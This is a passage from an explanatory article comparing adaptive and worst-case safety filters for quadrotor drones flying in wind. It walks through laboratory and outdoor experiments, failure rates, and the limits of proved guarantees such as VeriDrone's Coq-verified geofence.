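With a fixed-model filter, the vehicle hovered beside the cylinder for about 8 seconds and then crashed into it. With the adaptive filter, it hovered for more than twice as long with the fan running and never crossed the safety limit, where the barrier function h is zero. In another experiment, the vehicle had to fly past the cylinder to a goal. It crossed the limit in six of eight flights with the fixed-model filter and in none of eight with the adaptive one. The filters differed only in whether they adapted. If adaptation made no difference, all six crossings would occur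 with the fixed-model filter in only about one in 290 such experiments.

AL-Sunni and colleagues also hung a weight from the vehicle on a rope, so that the disturbance kept changing as the weight swung. The adaptive filter kept the vehicle within the limit, both with the weight attached and when the researchers cut the rope in flight. They could not repeat the cut with the fixed-model filter, because the vehicle had already crossed the limit with the weight attached.

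This filter protects the vehicle only from horizontal collisions. Its model does not include altitude, so the flights cannot show whether adaptation would have prevented the loss of lift that brought the 2017 quadrotor to the floor.

Tonkens and colleagues did include height. Their quadrotor had to fly through a narrow passage between two known obstacles, with a fan blowing inside it. With a non-adaptive filter, whose model included no wind, the vehicle was blown into an obstacle in every trial. The adaptive filter got it through in nine of ten attempts. The researchers suspect that uneven wind from the fan destabilised the vehicle in the remaining attempt.

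Their program recalculates the safe set during the flight. When the wind rises, the program at first lets the value of each state fall but not rise, so the set shrinks until it is safe under the new disturbance bound. After that, the program lets the set grow again. In the passage, the set shrank slightly when the vehicle met the wind and grew afterwards, so the vehicle could continue to its goal.

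However, the vehicle had no wind sensor. The researchers simulated one, and they had fitted a disturbance bound to each fan speed before the flights. The experiment therefore tested how the filter responds once the wind has been identified, but didn't test the identification itself. The researchers could also have used the fitted bounds to build a worst-case filter that assumed the strongest wind from take-off. Without a comparison against such a filter, we cannot tell whether the vehicle needed adaptation or only a wider bound.

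The model in these flights also keeps the separation between sideways and vertical motion that probably failed in 2017. With φ for the tilt and T for the thrust divided by mass, its equations are:

sideways acceleration = 9.8 · tan φ

vertical acceleration = T − 9.8

The model adds the wind's velocity to the vehicle's own. Tilting does not reduce lift in this model, because T is the upward part of the thrust at any tilt. A real vehicle tilted at 20° needs about 6% more total thrust than a level one to produce the same T. This matters little while the motors have thrust to spare, but a filter that uses this model cannot predict when they will reach their limit.

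### A filter that learns the wind with a neural network

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38 g Crazyflie around a figure-eight course past two obstacles, in a 7.6 m/s wind from three box fans. The filter had to keep the vehicle at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. They flew each filter five times, for 150 seconds each time.

Their filter trains a small neural network on recent flight data to predict the disturbance. Because the network may be wrong, a separate calculation compares its predictions with newer measurements that the network has not trained on. The calculation finds a margin that covers 90% of the recent errors, with more weight on the newest, and the filter guards against every disturbance within that margin of the prediction. The margin is wide when the network predicts poorly, which makes the filter cautious, and it narrows as the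 network improves, so the vehicle can fly closer to the obstacles.

The older adaptive filters in the comparison assume that the disturbance follows a known pattern and estimate only its strength. One version assumes a constant push, and another assumes one that grows with distance from the centre of the room.

| Filter | Time past the safety limit | Average distance from obstacle surface |
|---|---|---|
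| Worst-case | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Older adaptive, constant push | 53.01% | 6 cm |
| Older adaptive, push growing with distance | 53.14% | 6 cm |
| New, starts training after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| New, starts training after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |
| New, trained beforehand on 150 s of data | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| New, trained beforehand on 300 s of data | 1.38% | 12 cm |

The new filter was far safer than the older adaptive ones, but the worst-case filter was safer still. It kept the vehicle about twice as far from the obstacles as the 13 cm the vehicle averaged without wind. The extra distance doesn't matter if the vehicle only has to pass a wall, but it may if the vehicle has to get close to photograph it.

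All four versions of the new filter crossed the limit at times. The last two rows of the table are inconsistent with Pan and colleagues' statement that the filter trained beforehand preserved safety throughout the experiment. Most crossings were small. Averaged over the five flights, the version that waited for 20 seconds of data went about half a centimetre past the limit at its worst, but the version that waited for only 4 seconds went about 12 cm past it.

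These crossings are consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the true disturbance lies within the margin with a chosen probability, 90% in these flights. The proof also assumes known limits on how quickly the disturbance and the vehicle's motion can change. For the flights, the researchers instead used a simpler margin based on disturbances estimated from successive readings, which makes the margin only as reliable as those estimates.

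A filter that uses the fully proved margin can be more conservative than the worst-case filter that adaptation was meant to improve on. In a simulation with a push that alternated between towards and away from an obstacle, it stayed 2.6 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.6 m for a worst-case filter and 0.4 m for a filter with the simpler margin. None of the three crossed the limit.

### Wind that strengthens along the way

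A vehicle can fly from calm air into strong wind while the fan runs at a constant speed. An adaptive filter may act too late if it measures the wind at the vehicle's current position and uses that value for the path ahead. *From Space to Time* addresses this case with a simulated drone that flies down between tall buildings, where the wind grows stronger towards the street.

For a moving vehicle, wind that changes from place to place is also wind that changes over time. The researchers calculated a family of value functions in advance, each for a disturbance bound that grows at a particular rate. During the flight, the computer estimates the present disturbance and how fast it is growing. It then works out how long the disturbance would take to reach the largest value the designers allow for:

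time to return = (largest disturbance − present disturbance) / rate of growth

Suppose the largest disturbance is 4 m/s² and the present one is 1 m/s². If the disturbance grows by 0.5 m/s² every second, it will reach its largest value in 6 seconds. If it grows by 2 m/s² every second, it will take 1.5 seconds. The filter lets the vehicle go only where it can still get back to a fallback region within that time. This is a region where the vehicle would be safe even in the strongest wind, such as the open sky above the buildings.

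The researchers simulated 50 flights with each filter, each with a different random wind and ten goals to visit. One filter switched between value functions to match the current wind and treated that wind as constant. The drone left its permitted region or hit something in 96% of those flights. It never did so with a worst-case filter, but it often stayed in the region where it started. With the new filter, the drone failed in only 2% of flights and got closer to the goals than with any other filter.

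The 2% failure rate comes from value functions calculated on a grid, which works only for models with few variables. For larger models, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the value functions, and the failure rate rose to 34%. They attribute the increase mainly to errors in the network, since many of the failures happened outside the windy areas, where the filter had the correct wind.

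The researchers also flew a Crazyflie between stacks of boxes, using a six-variable model and the neural network. It crashed in four of five flights with the filter that assumed a constant wind, and in none of five with the new filter. Real gusts upset the small vehicle too much, so the researchers imitated wind by altering the position readings that the controller received, which made the vehicle correct for apparent pushes. Because the air was still, the flights tested the filter's calculations but not the effects of wind on lift and balance.

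The method needs a measurable disturbance, a known limit on its size and a fallback region that the vehicle can reach. It also uses the disturbance's recent rate of growth to predict its near future. If the drone rounds a corner and the disturbance starts growing much faster, the calculated time to return will be too long until the next measurement. In these tests, measurements came only four or five times a second.

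### A bank of candidate models

The filter of AL-Sunni and colleagues uses the vehicle's recent motion to choose from a bank, a fixed list of models that differ in wind strength or other unknown quantities. It needs no wind sensor and no trained network.

Suppose the bank for the altitude model contains downward pushes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s². After each reading, the computer uses the previous state and command to calculate what each model would have predicted for the present. It adds up each model's squared prediction errors over the last few steps, then keeps the model with the smallest total and any other whose total is within a chosen tolerance of it. The filter then looks for the command closest to the requested one that satisfies the barrier condition for every remaining model.

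The tolerance is useful because several models can fit a short stretch of data almost equally well. At 50 readings a second, models that differ by 1 m/s² predict speeds only 2 cm/s apart after one step. If the speed readings contain errors of about that size, one step is not enough to reliably distinguish a push of 3 m/s² from one of 4 m/s². A filter that keeps both models guards against the stronger push. The filter uses only the best fit if the tolerance is zero, and becomes a worst-case filter if the tolerance is large enough to keep the whole bank.

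The filter's totals cover only the last five steps in simulation and the last three in the flights, so data from before a change drops out after 0.1 and 0.06 seconds respectively. In the earlier Gaussian process example, by contrast, 20 old readings from calm air delayed detection by more than a second. But using fewer steps makes the ranking more sensitive to noise, and with a single step it depends entirely on one noisy reading.

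The proof requires the bank to contain a model that is at least as pessimistic as reality for every possible command, and the filter to keep that model. The true wind itself need not be in the bank. If the true push is 3.4 m/s², the model with 4 m/s² is pessimistic enough, but the model with 3 m/s² fits the data better. With a tolerance of zero, the filter would keep only the 3 m/s² model and underestimate the push. If the true push is 5 m/s², no model in this bank is pessimistic enough, whatever the tolerance.

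The computer cannot determine in flight how large the tolerance has to be, so the researchers chose it by experiment. In simulation, a larger tolerance kept the vehicle further from obstacles. The median closest approach was 16.7 cm with a tolerance of zero and 26.7 cm with the largest they tried. But they set the tolerance to zero in every real flight. For those flights, their bank contained 250,000 combinations of sideways forces, so neighbouring models were almost identical, and the best fit could be very close to the truth if the readings were good. The flights showed that the filter can adapt quickly, but did not test the protection that comes from keeping several models.

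A command affects a vehicle's speed before its position, so the barrier condition must also limit how fast the vehicle approaches an obstacle. Another assumption in the proof is that a speed acceptable just before the wind changes is still acceptable just after. This assumption would fail for the vehicle in the worked calculation, descending at 2 m/s at a height of 0.5 m, if the push suddenly rose from 2 to 3 m/s², even with a filter that identified the new push at once.

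### Twenty-six starts on a simulated course

AL-Sunni and colleagues compared their filter with others on a simulated course through five gates. The quadrotor had to descend past ten obstacles, through gaps that alternated between left and right. A sideways wind reversed direction three times during the descent, and an unknown payload added 30% to the vehicle's mass. The ordinary controller aimed straight at the goal, so any steering around obstacles had to come from the filter.

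Each filter started from the same 26 random positions. The new filter had a bank of 11,341 models covering wind, air resistance and payload. For comparison, the researchers gave one filter the true values at every step.

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true values | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New filter with a bank of models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
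| Adaptive, gradual estimate with a safety margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive, L1 method | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Adaptive, disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Worst-case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed-model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter's perfect safety record is misleading because the vehicle stayed safe without completing the course. The filter made it climb out of the course within 0.35 seconds, and it never came back.

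The comparison may also be unfair to worst-case filters. In this simulation, each filter could have one condition on total thrust and another on tilt. The thrust condition cannot steer a level vehicle sideways, so the researchers added the tilt condition to guide it around obstacles. They describe worst-case protection only for thrust. The worst-case filter may have failed to reach the goal partly because it lacked this steering, not only because it was too cautious.

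The three older adaptive filters had a different handicap because they treated everything unknown as an added push, whereas the new filter's bank included the payload. A payload reduces the acceleration the vehicle gets from each unit of thrust, so its effect depends on the command.

The vehicle in the worked calculation has a full thrust of 15.8 m/s² before gravity. With 30% more mass, it needs 12.7 of those 15.8 units to hover. A filter designed for the original mass models the extra weight as a downward push of 2.9 m/s². At full thrust, it predicts an upward acceleration of about 3.1 m/s², but the heavier vehicle gets only 2.4 m/s². From a descent of 2 m/s, the vehicle needs about 85 cm to stop instead of the predicted 65 cm. A loss of lift from tilting causes the same kind of error, since it also grows with thrust.

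The simulation shows that a filter can do very well when its bank includes the right unknowns. But the researchers did not give the older filters a payload to estimate, so the comparison does not show whether ranking a bank of models is better than the other ways of estimating. When they varied the size of the bank, adding the payload reduced the prediction error, while most further additions made little difference.

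### When no command satisfies the condition

All 21 collisions with the older adaptive filters happened the same way. Near an obstacle, the filter could not find a command within the motors' limits that satisfied all its conditions. The program then applied the ordinary controller's command unchanged, and that controller was steering straight for the goal.

Engineers call such a condition infeasible. In the earlier barrier example, the falling quadrotor had to accelerate upward at 3.5 m/s² or more even under the worst push. Full thrust gives it 7 m/s² in still air, which is enough against a push of 2 m/s². If an adaptive filter raised its estimate of the push to 4 m/s², the motors would have to supply 7.5 m/s², which is more than they can.

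At this point, full thrust would miss the condition by only 0.5 m/s². If the program instead passes on a zero-thrust command from the learning controller, the vehicle falls freely. The filter then stops protecting the vehicle because it has correctly detected a stronger wind. A program could instead apply the command that comes closest to satisfying the condition, which here is full thrust. The safe command of Fisac and colleagues works like this, since it exists even when V will fall whatever the command.

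That change would not have prevented every collision, since some vehicles may already have been too close or too fast. But the collision counts depend on both the quality of the estimates and the choice of emergency command, so the older filters might have scored better with a different command.

A value function calculated from the game largely avoids the problem as long as its bound is correct, because it accounts for the motors' limits. The simulated filters used simple distances to obstacles, which don't account for those limits, so AL-Sunni and colleagues have to assume in their proof that a suitable command exists at every step. Their filter passed the test from all 26 starts, but the method does not guarantee that it will always find such a command.

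### The time needed to update a safe set

Designers accept this risk because recalculating a safe set takes time. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), Herbert, Choi and colleagues tried to make the recalculation fast enough for a quadrotor model with ten variables. A grid with 50 points for each variable would have nearly 100,000 trillion points, far too many to calculate.

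They first split the model into a four-variable part for each of the two horizontal directions and a two-variable part for altitude. With this split, an update took about three hours. Starting from the previous safe set instead of from nothing reduced this to 22 minutes. Calculating the set on a coarse grid before refining it cut the time to about 2 minutes. When the computer also ran the rest of the simulation, an update took 207 seconds on average.

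During those 207 seconds, the simulated vehicle kept to a smaller set inside an inner contour of the old value function. This protects it only if the old disturbance bound still holds along at least one of these inner contours. The vehicle also could not follow its whole course until the new safe set was ready.

The split also has a drawback, because it assumes that altitude and horizontal motion do not affect each other. Fisac and colleagues blamed this assumption for the 2017 collisions. Herbert and colleagues limited the commanded tilt to 14°, at which a vehicle loses only 3% of its lift. The assumption is reasonable within that limit, but it would fail in a wind that requires more tilt.

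They also simulated the 2017 fan experiment with the two-variable altitude model. Their method updated the safe set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for recomputing it from scratch. This hardly shortened the vehicle's wait, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of that time.

In this simulation, the fan pushed the vehicle upwards. After the update, the filter let the vehicle approach the lower limit again, because the wind helped keep it off the ground. The real fan had the opposite effect. The simulation therefore shows that updating the filter can remove unnecessary restrictions when the wind helps, but it does not reproduce the failure that made the 2017 test important.

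The update times in the newer work are much shorter, though the computers do different jobs:

| Work | What the computer updates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Safe set for ten variables, in three parts | 207 s |
| Tonkens and colleagues | One step of the safe set for four variables | 0.2–0.5 s |
| Pan and colleagues | Neural network that predicts the disturbance | 0.5 s |
| Pan and colleagues | Margin around the prediction | 0.1 s |
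| *LBA-CBF* | Ranking of 11,341 models | 0.001 s |

Ranking the models is quick because the computer changes only the model in the barrier condition. It keeps the same barrier function, so it does not recompute which states are safe. Keeping the same function can also make the condition infeasible when the model changes.

Tonkens and colleagues do recalculate the safe set, but this takes more than one step. After a change, each step takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to calculate and adds 0.1 seconds to the period for which the new function can guarantee safety. The guaranteed period therefore grows more slowly than real time until the calculation settles, at which point the guarantee has no time limit. In another of their experiments, where a hidden obstacle came into view, the calculation settled in less than 2 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

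In the model-check example, the vehicle was descending at 2 m/s from a height of 1 m and had only 0.17 seconds to detect the wind and start braking. A bank of models could respond in that time if five readings are enough. A full recalculation would take too long, so a quicker check would have to make the vehicle brake or retreat first. The slower methods are better suited to winds that the vehicle meets gradually or while it has plenty of room.

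### The same filters in different hands

The researchers in each paper tested their own method and chose the course, the wind and the settings of the rival filters. Two of the papers include the same older method, a gradual estimate with a safety margin, with widely different results. It was safe from 88% of the starting points in the simulation by AL-Sunni and colleagues, but in the flights by Pan and colleagues, the quadrotor using it spent more than half the time past the safety limit.

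The winds and courses differed, but tuning also matters. Pan and colleagues report that the older method is very sensitive to its settings. In their simulations with a single obstacle that attracted the vehicle with a steady pull, a carefully tuned version avoided the obstacle, while a poorly tuned one spent 94% of the time past the limit. No setting they tried kept the vehicle safe when the push alternated. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's, so a comparison can favour the new method even if they try to be fair.

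Worst-case filters had equally mixed results. One left the simulated course at once, while another completed the figure-eight and spent less time past the limit than any adaptive filter. The second filter took its bound from measured data, which probably made it less cautious than a filter with a very wide fixed bound. Its success suggests that a well-chosen bound can compete with adaptation when the wind stays within a range designers can measure beforehand.

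The number of flights was also small. At 95% confidence, eight flights without a crossing rule out only failure rates above 31%. Nine successes in ten flights rule out rates above 39%, and five in five rule out rates above 45%. At the same failure rate as in simulation, the neural-network filter that failed in 34% of its simulated flights would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing five real flights in a row.

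All the flights took place indoors, where cameras measured the vehicle's position. This removes an important source of error, because a filter that infers the wind from motion can produce a false estimate when a position reading is wrong. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that their precise measurements and simulated sensing avoid some of the main difficulties of a complete system. A vehicle outdoors would have to estimate its position with its own sensors, in changing wind that nobody controls.

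## Outdoor flights and accident reports

*“Provably Safe” in the Wild* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2020) reports outdoor tests of a quadrotor's safety filter at Carnegie Mellon University. The quadrotor estimated its position from camera images and did its calculations on board. The filter failed to keep the quadrotor safe in 4 of 16 field tests.

The researchers give three main reasons: sudden errors in the estimated state, external disturbances they had not accounted for, and a delay before the vehicle produced the commanded acceleration. Wind would count as an external disturbance, but in the abstract they mention only "exogenous disturbances". The study is therefore good evidence that a filter with a proof can fail outdoors, though it provides only weak evidence about the role of wind in such failures.

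### Three ways to defeat the same filter

Ho and colleagues used an exponential control barrier function, which takes both distance and speed into account. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the condition is:

acceleration away from obstacle ≥ k₁ · approach speed − k₀ · distance

The designer chooses the positive numbers k₁ and k₀. Suppose k₁ is 3 per second, k₀ is 2 per second squared, and the vehicle is approaching at 1 m/s. At a distance of 2 m, the right side is −1 m/s², so the vehicle may still accelerate towards the obstacle at up to 1 m/s². At a distance of 1 m, the right side is +1 m/s², so the vehicle has to brake at 1 m/s² or more.

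Each of the three causes can defeat this condition:

- If the cameras put the obstacle at 2 m when it is really at 1 m, the filter allows the vehicle to speed up when it should be braking.
- If an unexpected push of 1.5 m/s² acts towards the obstacle, a vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² still gains speed.
- If the motors respond a fifth of a second late, the vehicle travels another 20 cm before it starts to slow down.

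Only the unexpected push requires wind or another outside force. A wider disturbance bound would help against it, but would not correct an error in the vehicle's estimated position. The model check from the 2017 flight might detect a sudden jump in that estimate, because the jump would look like a very large acceleration. Even then, the filter would have to choose a safe command using the wrong position.

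Four failures in 16 tests is a rate of 25%, but the true rate is uncertain with so few tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 52%. A failure to maintain safety is also not necessarily a crash, since a vehicle can cross a safety limit without hitting anything.

### A quadrotor stuck outside its box

The VeriDrone project team at the University of California San Diego built a filter to limit a quadrotor's altitude, its position to the left and right, and its speed in both directions. They proved in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the vehicle would stay within these limits whatever the pilot did. The proof used a simple model of the vehicle that left out wind.

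In flight, the quadrotor occasionally left the box, usually by less than 1 m. It sometimes got stuck there. According to VeriDrone's *Quadcopter stuck outside boundaries* (2015), the pilot tried to steer back towards the middle, but the filter ignored his commands.

The filter checked each command and replaced any it classified as unsafe with a default. When the vehicle was outside the box, the filter rejected every command, including those that would have brought the vehicle back. The default was then to accelerate the vehicle towards the middle if it was moving away, and to command zero acceleration if it was already moving towards the middle.

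The filter repeated this decision every hundredth of a second, which made the return very slow. Suppose the default acceleration is 2 m/s² and the vehicle is motionless half a metre outside the box. After one step, it is moving inwards at 2 cm/s, so the filter stops accelerating it. In still air, the vehicle takes about 25 seconds to get back. If a wind accelerates it outwards at 0.5 m/s², it loses its inward speed within a few steps and needs another push. Its average speed drops to less than 1 cm/s, and the return takes more than a minute. If the wind accelerates it outwards at more than 2 m/s², the vehicle drifts further away.

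Fisac and colleagues' filter does not have this defect. It gives the safe command whenever V is zero or less, so it keeps pushing a vehicle that has left the safe set back towards safety. However, a vehicle that crosses the edge of an invisible box can fly back, but the quadrotor in the fan test had no room to recover once it reached the floor.

### Why the proof did not cover recovery

VeriDrone's theorem states that a vehicle that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. If wind pushes the vehicle out, it no longer meets the theorem's starting condition, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. The theorem would hold equally for a filter that brings the vehicle back, leaves it hovering outside, or drives it further away.

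VeriDrone's *Model meets reality* (2015) proposed also proving how a vehicle behaves outside the safe region. The team started from Lyapunov stability, a set of definitions from control theory that describe how a system behaves near a resting point. The quadrotor has no single point where it should rest, so the team replaced distance from a point with distance from the safe region.

The weakest definition of stability requires only that a vehicle starting close to the region stays close, so a vehicle stuck just outside the region can satisfy it. Asymptotic stability also requires the vehicle to return eventually, but sets no time limit. The team therefore preferred exponential stability, which requires the distance to the region to shrink at least as fast as an exponential curve. If the distance starts at 50 cm and the curve falls at a rate of 1 per second, at most about 18 cm remains after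 one second and 2.5 cm after three.

A control barrier function can provide this kind of recovery if some command satisfies its condition outside the set too. Because h is negative there, the condition that its rate of change be at least −γh makes h increase. With γ = 1 per second and h = −0.5 m, the filter must bring the vehicle back at at least 0.5 m/s.

A steady wind can still keep the vehicle from returning fully to the set. Suppose an unmodelled wind subtracts 0.2 m/s from the rate at which h increases. At 20 cm outside the set, the condition requires a return speed of 0.2 m/s, which the wind cancels, so a vehicle that does only what the condition requires stops there. A larger γ brings this point closer to the set but needs stronger commands.

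The VeriDrone team recognised this problem and suggested borrowing the integral term from an ordinary controller. This term adds up the error over time, so a vehicle that stays 20 cm outside the region receives an increasingly strong command until it overcomes the wind or reaches the limit of its motors. The team also suggested having the filter minimise a measure of badness, such as distance from the region. By October 2015, it had not verified or tested either remedy.

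The original theorem alone took months to prove. *Verification of Sampled-Data Systems using Coq*, a thesis from the same university, notes that proofs about practical systems of this kind often require an impractical amount of manual work. A simpler precaution is to end the box well before any hazard. If the vehicle usually overshoots by less than 1 m, ending the box 1 m before a wall keeps most overshoots from reaching it. An open field has room for this margin, but in the 2.8 m high laboratory room, leaving 1 m at both the floor and the ceiling would leave only 0.8 m to fly in.

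### A crash with another cause

The first flight test of VeriDrone's filter had also ended in a crash. The pilot was pushing against the left edge of the box and gave full throttle. The vehicle should have climbed along the edge, but it suddenly dropped, and he was too slow to switch the filter off.

VeriDrone's *Strange behavior of quadcopter at boundaries* (2015) traces the fall to the program's logic combined with a missing measurement. The filter split each command into a sideways and a vertical acceleration. It was designed to replace only the unsafe sideways part, but it also checked whether the vertical part was within a range that the vehicle could certainly combine with any permitted sideways acceleration. Full throttle was outside that range, so the filter replaced both parts. The default vertical acceleration was zero because the vehicle was hovering.

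A command of zero vertical acceleration should have kept the quadrotor hovering. But the team had forgotten to measure how much throttle it needed for a given acceleration, and had used a setting that worked in a simulator. That setting gave far too little throttle, so the quadrotor fell when commanded to hover.

Fisac and colleagues measured the corresponding constants by putting their vehicle on a scale. Without this measurement, an error in thrust can easily exceed a disturbance bound. If the motors deliver 30% less than the 9.8 m/s² needed to hover, the disturbance is −2.9 m/s² even in still air, well outside the fan test's ±2 m/s² bound.

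VeriDrone's *Improper quadcopter orientation* (2015) reports that in further tests, the filter's estimate of the vehicle's sideways position was completely wrong. While the pilot hovered well inside the box, the filter suddenly rolled the vehicle hard to the right because it had calculated that the vehicle was outside. Ho and colleagues later encountered the same problem.

Wind or some other unmodelled force pushed the quadrotor out of its box, but its crash on another occasion came from the throttle setting and the filter's logic. An observer who knew only that the filter was proved and that the two events had happened might have blamed wind for both. The team could tell the causes apart because they knew the program and could reconstruct each decision.

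A simpler filter, which limited only altitude, did better. The team tested it in September 2015 with the throttle fully open and the pilot flying aggressively near the upper limit. According to VeriDrone, the filter kept the vehicle within its bounds and still let the pilot steer in other directions.

### Stopping a racing drone at 104 km/h

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) built a similar invisible box, called a geofence, for a much faster vehicle. A pilot flew the drone outdoors, and a small onboard computer altered his commands near the boundary. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supplied the drone's state 400 times a second.

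Like the F-16's safety system, the drone's computer repeatedly simulated what would happen if a backup controller took over, here to stop the drone. The value of the barrier function, h_I, is the smallest margin during this simulated stop. The state is safe if the drone could slow almost to a standstill without leaving the box.

The filter then mixed the pilot's command with the backup command. The pilot's share was:

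λ = 1 − exp(−β · h_I / v)

Here v is the speed towards the boundary and β is a setting. The pilot's share is 95% when β · h_I / v is 3, 39% when it is 0.5, and zero at the boundary. Dividing by speed makes the filter intervene earlier when the drone approaches quickly.

In one test, the pilot accelerated to 104 km/h towards a boundary and kept trying to cross it. The drone began to brake 15 m away and came no closer than 1.7 m. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone descended at up to 60 km/h before the filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground. The lower boundary was at 0.5 m. The researchers also plot four flights in which the drone approached a boundary two to four times each, and it stayed inside every time.

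The design addresses the problem that trapped VeriDrone's vehicle. If the backup controller only stopped the drone at the boundary, the pilot would have no control there and could not fly away. The backup controller therefore moves the drone inwards when it comes too close to the boundary, which returns control to the pilot. In *Response to Reviews on Manuscript RA-L 21-2636*, Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier version could get stuck at the boundary. The newer controller would also steer the drone back from outside the box, but the drone never left the box in the reported flights, so those flights did not test this recovery.

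### How much wind the racing drone could have tolerated

Singletary and colleagues do not report the wind speed, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how an unexpected push would have affected the drone's stopping distance. The drone stopped from 104 km/h in about 13.3 m, an average deceleration of 31 m/s², more than three times gravitational acceleration. If it had otherwise braked in the same way, an additional push of 3 m/s² towards the boundary would have lengthened the stop to 14.7 m, still 30 cm short of the boundary. A push of 4 m/s² would have carried it about 25 cm past the boundary, unless the filter had responded by braking harder.

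A push of 3 m/s² removes half the braking of the quadrotor in the worked calculation but only about a tenth of the racing drone's. Powerful motors can therefore hide a model error that would be serious for a weaker vehicle.

The researchers also left air resistance out of the model because they thought it only helps the drone slow down. That is true in still air, but air resistance depends on the drone's speed relative to the air, so a wind blowing towards the boundary can reverse its direction. In a 10 m/s tailwind, a drone that has slowed to 5 m/s over the ground is pushed towards the boundary because the air is moving faster than the drone.

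One reviewer pointed out that a quadrotor cannot deliver full thrust and maximum torque at once, which is the same conflict between lift and balance as in the sideways-wind example. Singletary and colleagues replied that their formal guarantee applies only to the simplified model, but that the model's errors were negligible for safety. Their flights support this for the drone and conditions they tested, but do not show how strong a wind would make the errors matter.

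The four plotted flights contain between eight and sixteen approaches, none of which failed. If this filter had failed 25% of the time, it would have had about a 10% chance of completing eight approaches without a failure and a 1% chance of completing sixteen. But this doesn't show that it was more reliable than the filter at Carnegie Mellon. The racing drone had satellite positioning, strong motors and an open space, while the other vehicle relied on cameras, and any of these differences could explain the results.

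### Field tests that include wind

*Distributed Motion Planning for Multiple Quadrotors in Presence of Wind Gusts* (2023) describes a planner for groups of quadrotors. When wind disturbs the vehicles, the planner has to keep producing new routes, and the resulting delay can lead to safety violations. Control barrier functions help the vehicles avoid one another without a new plan for every disturbance.

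The researchers simulated up to 50 quadrotors and then flew up to six outdoors. They report fast planning and say the barrier functions were useful. Their abstract does not give the outdoor wind speed or the separation distance, so it does not show how close the vehicles came to the limits of the method.

Neither the 2025 drone flights of Torens and colleagues nor the 2026 F-16 tests tested a safety filter in wind that its model did not cover. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports a hardware demonstration at the University of Houston in which a drone had a proof that it would stay within safe limits during gusts. It calls the work "lab-stage".

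DroneXL expects regulators to require such guarantees before they permit delivery flights or flights over crowds, because a good record alone would not be enough.

### What an accident in strong wind can show

Most drones in everyday use have controllers with no proof of safety, but their manufacturers often state a maximum wind speed. Because there is no proof, a crash above that limit is not an example of a failed theorem, though it does show what can happen outside the declared operating conditions.

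Even a careful pilot can exceed such a limit without noticing. Suppose a drone has a wind limit of 10 m/s and a top airspeed of 12 m/s, and the pilot measures a wind of 8 m/s at a height of 2 m. Under a common rule of thumb for open ground, wind speed grows with the seventh root of height, so the wind at 100 m would be about 14 m/s. Even at full speed into the wind, the drone would drift downwind at 2 m/s, or 1.2 km in ten minutes.

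At 20 m, the wind would be about 11 m/s, so the drone could fly home slowly if the pilot brought it down in time. Climbing would take it into stronger wind, even though climbing was the right response to the fan on the laboratory floor.

If this drone hit a building, investigators such as the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch could compare its flight log with weather records and the manufacturer's limit, but they might still find several causes. The pilot took off in a rising wind and measured it too low, the drone drifted out of sight, and perhaps the battery ran out and forced a landing. Removing any one of these might have prevented the collision. Fisac and colleagues could repeat their flight with one part of the filter switched on, but investigators cannot repeat the accident in the same wind with a different pilot or program.

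Accident reports also leave out most of the flights needed to calculate a risk. A pilot who exceeds a wind limit and lands safely has little reason to tell anyone, so three reported crashes above the limit could come from 30 such flights or from 30,000. Research papers can instead favor successful flights, because they make better demonstrations. Singletary and colleagues mention a large number of tests but present only some in detail. Ho and colleagues give the number of tests and failures, so a reader can calculate a failure rate for their vehicle and conditions.
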